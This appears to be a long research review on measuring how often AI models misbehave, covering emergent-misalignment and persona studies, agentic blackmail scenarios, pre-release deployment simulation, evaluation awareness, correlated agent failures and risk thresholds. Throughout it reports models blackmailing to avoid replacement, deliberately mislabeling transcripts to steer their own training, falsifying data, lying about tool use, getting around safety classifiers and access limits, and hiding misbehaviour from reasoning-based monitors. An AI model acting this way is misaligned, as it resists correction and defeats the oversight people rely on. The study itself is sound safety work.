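Sampling more responses would establish how often a model misbehaves, but it wouldn't show why. One model might misbehave at random in 3% of its answers, while another adopts a bad persona in 5% of conversations and misbehaves in 60% of its answers in those conversations. Both misbehave on the first question 3% of the time, so counting misbehavior in first answers can't distinguish them, no matter how many separate conversations are sampled.

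A second question in the same conversation is far more informative. After a bad first answer, the random model still has a 3% chance of answering badly, and the model with the persona has a 60% chance. Another bad answer favors the persona by 20 to 1, while a good answer favors the random model by only about 2.4 to 1. If a tester followed up all three failures and two of the follow-ups were bad, the evidence would favor the persona by about 165 to 1.

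This calculation assumes that earlier answers don't affect a model that slips at random. Real models may copy their own mistakes, so a second failure can't by itself prove that a persona is involved. The example shows where to look for evidence, but a real test would need to control for copying.

### Evidence on noise and judge error

Noise can't explain the main results. Training on correct answers about the same subjects didn't produce emergent misalignment, and the control version of the blackmail scenario produced no blackmail in 100 runs per model.

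Judge error is still a reasonable explanation for three flagged answers in 100. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, against human labels for 320 responses. The judge flagged 85.1% of the misaligned answers and 1.1% of the others. At that false-alarm rate, a perfectly behaved model would get at least three flags in 100 answers about a tenth of the time. Reading the three answers takes almost no time and would usually show whether the judge was wrong.

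But the judge can also undercount misaligned responses. In a separate check of 80 responses, a human confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged as misaligned and found 20 more that it had missed.

Harmless training data may also lead a model to give answers that really are bad. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and, separately, on answers with crude toilet themes. The judge scored 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent responses as misaligned, respectively. Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, but none after training on popular ones. A rate of 3% therefore isn't good evidence that a particular dataset made a model malicious, unless a comparison model trained on harmless but unusual data misbehaves clearly less often.

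### Evidence on personas

The persona reading has the best evidence from inside models. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their bad behavior.

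Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature raised a normal model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or one called AntiGPT. The original model's reasoning more often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

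Haseeb and Tahir looked for a shared mechanism in *attention heads*, the components that carry information between tokens. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Three heads ranked among the five most important in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each copy with the outputs those heads would have had in the original model. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The final test used only nine prompts, but a common mechanism is hard to explain if the bad responses are unrelated slips.

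The model may have a persistent change that makes bad answers more likely everywhere, with sampling determining which responses show it. None of this evidence shows that the model draws a new persona for each response. In the three Qwen copies, the internal shift toward misalignment was already present at the end of the prompt, before any word of the response had been sampled, on all ten prompts used to check it. The steering experiments also apply a constant push to every response, and some responses still come out well.

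If a bad persona were a complete character, we would also expect it to describe itself consistently. Early evidence seemed to support this. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' ratings of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 models, these ratings correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' answers.

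Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found exceptions in a wider test, reported in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one fitted it better. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned AI, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to between 65% and 97% of the test questions. The version trained on insecure code also recognized its own harmless answers 97% of the time, but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time.

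A model's description of itself is therefore an unreliable safety test. The result also counts against the idea that one malicious character explains everything these models do. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that misaligned models were less consistent in character than the original models. When both answered questionnaires in an assigned role, the misaligned models' answers to the same question varied more between repeats.

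The evidence on consistency within a conversation is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* put the same harmful answers into the context either as demonstrations of how to respond or as part of a document. In a human-checked sample, 26.3% of responses were broadly misaligned after demonstrations of bad sports advice, compared with 1.3% after the document version. Bad answers on one subject can therefore lead to misaligned responses on others without fine-tuning, if the model treats them as a pattern to continue. But as with the mirroring described earlier, the text in the context could explain this without a persona, and telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the model's internals.

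### Evidence on a stable goal

If a goal drives a model's misbehavior, the model should misbehave when doing so serves the goal and stop when it doesn't. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". In one version, they told the models that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way. In another, they said this about transcripts labeled "compliant" instead.

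Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time in the first version and 16.7% in the second, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% and 3.3% of the time. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers. When the researchers closed a loophole in the instructions, Mythos Preview mislabeled only 6.7% of transcripts in the first version, but 75.6% of its responses contained no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. Mislabeling and declining appear to serve the same aim, as we would expect if the model were pursuing a goal.

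This is the strongest behavioral evidence for a goal, but it is narrow. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, and models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels. Their fraud scenario is harder to explain with one stable goal. GPT-5.5 altered records to protect the founder in some runs, but in another it disobeyed his orders by warning his investors.

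In the 2025 study, much of the apparent goal came from the prompt. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80% of runs when it had the goal of serving American interests, and in none when it faced only replacement. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, arranged in opposing pairs. The model leaked the blueprints in 57% of runs when the goal was to serve American interests and 60% when it was to share benefits globally, but in only 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. A model pursuing a fixed goal of its own would not leak the blueprints at similar rates for opposing goals. Claude Opus 4's 86% blackmail rate with no assigned goal is better evidence of a motive such as self-preservation, although Anthropic suspects that faulty reasoning and distrust of the situation also contributed.

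The models' written reasoning supports the view that misbehavior comes from a goal more than the view that it is noise. Models wrote out the advantages of blackmail, wrote that it was unethical, and did it anyway. But written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the act, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist was among the harshest critics of the 2025 study. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes the charge that this approach is "deeply, offensively unserious work". Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the scenario is so bizarre that nobody can say what real situation it represents, or whether the model's behavior would be wrong in that situation. A useful test would describe a situation that might arise, show that the model would receive similar text, and explain how its response would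 do harm.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism of research on AI scheming. As Gupta and colleagues summarize it, the criticism is that this research repeats the mistakes of 1970s experiments on ape language by relying on anecdotes, attributing human traits too readily, and describing behavior in terms of beliefs and desires without justification. Gupta and colleagues add that some apparent resistance to shutdown came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish a task.

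One simple version of the scenario objection is that models misbehave because they recognize a test and play along. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation before acting, and drew 500 samples. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were playing along. It doesn't prove that the model held back because it believed it was being tested, since its statements were not assigned at random and may not have matched whatever drove its behavior.

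Nostalgebraist also tried to make the scenario more realistic. In three revised versions, a company was switching one of its products from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. Claude blackmailed someone in 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the change without trying to undermine it in only about half. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result because the situation was closer to ordinary use.

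Then nostalgebraist removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In one of the revised versions, none of the ten new runs showed any sign of self-preservation. If the rate had stayed near one half, the chance of that would have been about one in a thousand. But removing the instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The wording explains a great deal in the revised version but much less in the original, so blaming the scenario is too simple as a general answer.

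Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic but said that they were meant as an existence proof. Developers train models not to blackmail people even in strange situations, so a model that does it anyway shows a failure of that training. He also thought the model was probably continuing the text partly as a story would continue, but he didn't think this excused the behavior, because nobody wants a model that blackmails people whenever a situation resembles fiction.

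Olli Järviniemi, who led the UK experiment on environmental factors, separates three claims that people in the dispute tend to conflate. The first is that current safety training reliably prevents flagrant misbehavior. The second is that it doesn't, for whatever reason. The third is that it fails for the reasons theorists have long given for expecting alignment to be hard, such as the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. Järviniemi considers the blackmail results strong evidence against the first claim, but thinks they don't help to choose between the other two.

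This answers much of the criticism, but the main point of the criticism stands. One clear case of blackmail can refute a claim that training always prevents it, even if the case is contrived and the rate is low. Explaining the blackmail requires evidence from a test where the competing interpretations predict different results, such as the reversed labels in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues. Järviniemi proposes judging explanations by how well they predict a model's behavior in situations that the researchers did not use to develop them.

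## Misbehavior rates observed in deployed systems

A contrived scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often the model misbehaves with its users. Developers can study this rate more directly using their records of real conversations. They can count failures after a release, or take old conversations and see how a new model would have responded.

### Replaying real conversations

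In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to do the second of these, which it calls *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
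4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and have a judge label each response for the known kinds.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The fourth step gives the new model's mean rate for each kind of misbehavior, with the current model's traffic as the distribution $D$. The method samples only one new response per context, so it can't distinguish random slips from misbehavior that the context triggers.

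The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 as the judge, to check for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven concern unsafe content or conversations, such as help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from software that calls the model directly. The rates therefore don't cover all of OpenAI's traffic, and people may behave differently in the parts left out.

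For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They filed a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and a revised set on April 20, after improving the simulation. The public was already using GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

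The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
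| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The 20 observed rates for GPT-5.4 add up to about 1.4% of responses, and the share with any flag is lower if some responses fall into several categories. These rates count responses the judge flagged, not confirmed misbehavior. Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't remove the judge's errors. For extremism, one false alarm in 20,000 responses would account for the whole observed rate.

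The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a behavior would become more or less common when the change was large. The researchers compared its forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Over three changes of model, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

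Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe response to the difficult extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction, but the observed rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 74% of the time. The chance that any given forecast will be right is not 92%, because a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

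The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). This is more informative than the correlation between forecast and observed rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and model. A high correlation is easy to achieve because some categories are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

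The main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, and it failed. If the judge flags $K$ of $N$ responses and the forecast rate was $p$, the forecast's penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

The penalty is smallest when $p$ equals the observed rate. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher ($p$-value 0.66). Common behaviors affect the average most. The simulation's much lower penalty for lying about tools roughly offset its much higher penalty for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

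Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer to the observed rate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning of large changes than as a general replacement for last month's figures.

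A second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts. It did in 6 of 9 categories ($p = 0.047$), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### The test environment and the traffic

The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

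Two things could cause such an error: the simulation may not reproduce the real product, or users may bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{GPT-5.4 on old traffic}}{\text{GPT-5.4 on new traffic}} \times \frac{\text{GPT-5.4 on new traffic}}{\text{observed}}$$

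The first factor compares two replays by the same model, so it measures the change in traffic. The second compares a replay with real use on the same traffic, so it measures the faults of the test environment. If one factor were 2 and the other 0.5, they would cancel, and the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must have been off by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their sampling software differed from the real product's, and they have since fixed the mismatch.

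This is good news for the method because engineers can fix a test environment, although they can't control what users will ask. Before a release, a developer can also run much the same check by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model. If a behavior's rate in the replay is far from its observed rate, the forecast for the new model deserves little trust.

Rates also changed from week to week under the same model. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next. Changes between models were larger only at the upper end, where the biggest jumps came with new models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation.

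A rate measured over two weeks, as GPT-5.4's was, describes only those two weeks. With 700,000 conversations, the sampling error on a common behavior is small, but it doesn't measure how far the rate will drift by the summer. Williams and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on the most recent traffic available.

### Failures too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears is about 10%. At a billion conversations a week, the same failure would happen about 100 times a week. In its summary, OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

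More replays would lower that floor, as would sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterward. But neither would help if a new model has abilities that no old conversation would lead it to use.

The method can also miss a new kind of misbehavior that is common enough to appear, if nobody recognizes it. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind. The team had calculated that anything occurring in at least one response in 35,000 would very probably appear ten or more times, and assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared that often. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was new with GPT-5.1, when the researchers ran it on a simulation of that model.

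Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but weak evidence for choosing between them.

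### Rates for AI agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because the files and websites it acted on may have changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge compared a real run with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, where a perfect simulation would score 50%. Without those aids, the rate was 11.6%.

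OpenAI used this approach before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last step of every task. A monitoring program rated each run for severity from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking.

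Astra had 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol had 73 (0.135%). The 95% intervals are roughly 0.043% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.106% to 0.169% for Sol, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model had a flag at level 4, which is for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a level 4 rate of up to about one task in 18,000 for each model.

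A more serious doubt is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious acts but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have the same true rate. OpenAI's other tests suggest that many highly destructive acts can be recognized from the actions alone, so a difference that large is less likely for those acts, though it remains possible for subtler ones.

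A model's misbehavior rate can be very different in tests designed to provoke it. When the models met a barrier such as an access-denied error, Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI warns that rates on its difficult tests don't represent ordinary use. But Astra ranks as the safer model in both kinds of test, which is stronger evidence than either result would be alone.

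When Anthropic monitored real use of Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it sometimes saw the model try to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely try to gain improper access to a service. Such attempts appeared in under 0.01% of the completions Anthropic checked, about the same share as for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

That figure looks much lower than OpenAI's 0.063%, but the two can't be used to rank the companies' models, partly because they have different units. If a completion is a single output and a task takes 100 of them, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean anything from 0.01% of tasks, if the bad outputs filled a few tasks completely, to 1%, if each fell in a different task. The companies also count different acts, and Anthropic's figure comes from real work while OpenAI's comes from replays.

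Developers give their judgments of the gravest risks in words. Among its headline claims, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally as "very unlikely". The company treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk, and lists as a limitation that it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. In a later account of its security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviors before release "remains challenging".

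### How often models recognize a test

All of these measurements depend on models behaving in tests as they do in real use. Williams and colleagues checked how easily GPT-5.2 could tell the two apart. They first had separate copies of the model label finished runs as real use or as a test. They then had monitoring programs search the reasoning written during each run for statements that the run was an alignment test and for any mention of graders or oversight.

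| Source of the runs | Labeled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model recognized nearly every standard test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The 26.8% in the second column is an average over 15 sets of scheming tests with very different rates. One set supplied more than half of the runs and had a rate of 43.7%, while eight others had a rate of zero.

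Replayed chats were almost indistinguishable from real ones by these measures, but replayed agent runs were not. In OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3. Stated suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better result, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

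A low misbehavior rate can be nearly uninformative when a model often recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

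Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audit's misbehavior rates are too low, too high or about right.

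### Copies that fail together

A rate per conversation or per task doesn't show how failures cluster, and copies of a model that influence each other don't fail independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

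If a company runs agents in batches of 1,200 and each agent has, on average, a one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving, there will be an average of 1.2 failures per batch. But those failures could be distributed very differently across batches.

| How failures arise | Average failures per batch | Batches with no failures | Batches with ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | 1.2 | 30% | 1 in 1.8 million |
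| Teams of ten share a context and fail together | 1.2 | 89% | 1 in 9 |
| Failures come only in outbreaks of 700 agents | 1.2 | 99.8% | 1 in 583 |

A company with the first pattern constantly sees small failures and can learn from them. With the third pattern, it usually sees no failures until 700 agents fail at once. If it tested 100 batches (120,000 agents), it would see no failures 84% of the time. As with repeated samples from one context, the rule of three applies to the number of batches, not the number of agents.

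Shared causes need not involve communication. A faulty update to a system prompt, for example, reaches every conversation at once. Communication adds the possibility of growth. If each failing agent draws in $R$ others on average, one initial failure leads to

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

failures in total, as long as $R$ is below 1. That is 2 failures at $R = 0.5$ and 10 at $R = 0.9$. At $R$ above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach. A test that runs one agent at a time measures how often the first failure occurs but says nothing about $R$, and replaying conversations one by one has the same blind spot.

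OpenAI has begun to measure both parts. In one test, agents could reach a simulated message board that already contained instructions to misbehave. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If each bad message reached two agents like Sol, $R$ would be about 1.04. In a different test, a set of very hard hacking problems, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs. At that rate, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents tried.

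OpenAI designed the message-board test to provoke such behavior and chose the hacking problems for their difficulty, so neither rate applies to ordinary work. The tests also don't cover agents contacting each other while working for the same user in the same program, which OpenAI has noticed in internal use.

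## What rate of failure is tolerable

Even an accurate misbehavior rate doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to use. One failure in 100,000 uses might be excellent for spelling mistakes and disastrous for deleted databases. The usual starting point is *expected harm*, the average loss that a rate produces at a given volume of use:

$$H = N \times p \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of uses, $p$ is the failure rate per use, and $L$ is the average loss per failure.

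A model used a billion times a day might sometimes make a mild error, such as giving the wrong opening hours for a shop, and very rarely cause a catastrophe.

| | Mild error | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Average failures per day | 10,000 | 1 |
| Loss per failure | \$5 | \$10 billion |
| Expected loss per day | \$50,000 | \$10 billion |

The catastrophe is 10,000 times rarer than the other failure but does 200,000 times as much expected harm. At a rate of one in a billion responses, a model that gives a billion responses a day has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe on the first day. The two expected harms would be equal if the catastrophe happened once in 200 trillion responses, or about once every 550 years at this volume.

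Most uses give a model no chance to cause a catastrophe. If only one use in a million does, a rate of one catastrophe in a billion uses means the model causes one in every 1,000 uses where it could. A tester who can identify those uses in advance has a much easier rate to measure. The developer can also reduce the harm by giving the model dangerous access less often.

### When a failure cannot be undone

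The formula treats one loss of \$10 billion as equal to two billion losses of \$5. That is reasonable if losses add up, but not if a single failure ends everything that would have followed.

Suppose a company can repeat a gamble that has a 99% chance of increasing its wealth by 10% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. Each round gains 8.9% on average, so a company that goes by averages will always play again. After 500 rounds, its average wealth is enormous, but there is a 99.3% chance that it has nothing. The average is high only because of the rare case in which it never loses. Assigning an infinite loss to ruin doesn't help, because the expected harm is then infinite whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a quadrillion.

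For irreversible events, it makes more sense to limit the chance that the event happens at all. At a billion uses a day, keeping that chance below 1% over a year requires a failure rate below about one in 36 trillion. Confirming such a rate by plain sampling would take three centuries at a billion samples a day, with no failures in any of them.

The formula also goes wrong when one failure prevents later ones from being corrected. Suppose a monitoring program stops 99 of the 100 destructive actions that a company's agents attempt each day. If one agent switches the program off, the immediate loss is zero, but if nobody notices for 30 days, 2,970 more destructive actions get through. The loss from switching off the program has to include the damage from all of them.

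### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and industry

Regulators in other fields have set numerical limits on rare disasters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, ties its limits to the severity of a failure. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) covers changes to nuclear plants. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a person's yearly risk of death, and the consultancy Risktec lists the limits in common use.

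| Event | Guideline or limit |
|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Death of a worker, highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the public, highest tolerable risk | 1 in 10,000 per year |
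| Death of either, broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million per year |

The aviation figure comes from the Concorde program of the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They assumed that there were at most 100 types of catastrophic failure and divided the target equally among them, which allowed each type one per billion flight hours. The figure is therefore based on an accident rate and two rough guesses. The FAA has kept it because the resulting level of safety has proved acceptable in service.

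The nuclear figures come from a goal that a plant should add only 0.1% to the other risks people face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the boundaries "indicative values only" and uses them to decide how closely to examine a proposed change. If 100 reactors operated at the core-damage guideline, they would together have about one core-damage accident per century.

British safety regulators divide risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and those in the bottom region need little further action. A company must reduce risks in the middle region as far as is reasonably practicable. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries. HSE cautioned that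 the exact limits for nuclear power don't apply to every risk, since people accept some hazards more readily than others.

We can't apply any of these numbers directly to a language model, because the units differ. If an aircraft type flies 100 million hours in its lifetime, a failure at the aviation limit has about a 10% chance of ever happening. At the same rate per use, our model would average one catastrophe a day.

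### How engineers check a rate of one in a billion

Engineers calculate an airplane's rate of disasters from failures common enough to measure, rather than testing it for a billion hours. Suppose a disaster happens only if a part fails in flight while its backup is already broken and nobody has noticed. If the backup is broken at most one thousandth of the time and the part fails once in a million hours, the two coincide at most about once in a billion hours.

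This calculation depends on knowing how the parts fail, having records of how often they fail, and establishing that they fail independently. The FAA therefore calls for separate studies of shared causes, such as a fire or a maintenance error that could damage both parts. It also doesn't accept a calculated rate of one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates the failure can happen.

Language models lack most of this support. Engineers can't look up the failure rate of the part of a network that refuses dangerous requests, because nobody has identified such a part well enough to measure it. Copies of a model share the same weights, and a monitor built from a similar model may miss the same things. Incident records soon become outdated because developers replace their models often.

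Aviation doesn't quantify every risk either. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it relies partly on evidence that engineers specified and checked them rigorously. It also considers the probability of crew errors infeasible to quantify. The famous figure applies to equipment such as hydraulic pumps, but an AI agent that interprets instructions and chooses its own actions is more like the crew.

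Nuclear analysts estimate probabilities of human error, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns of three kinds of uncertainty in their results. The numbers put into the analysis may be wrong, the model connecting them may be wrong, or the analysis may leave something out. All three also affect estimates of how often language models misbehave, through small samples, doubtful extrapolations and triggers that nobody thought to test.

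### What AI rules and developers have set

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess four risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists them as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers and explains which it considers acceptable. It must add a safety margin, and it can proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

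The Code lets companies set any numerical limits themselves. Their tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". A company can therefore follow the Code without stating a maximum rate of misconduct.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because they directly state how much harm is too much. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base decisions on, so they recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) also argued for tiers that reflect expected harm, partly because defining an unacceptable level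 forces people to decide how much risk they will take.

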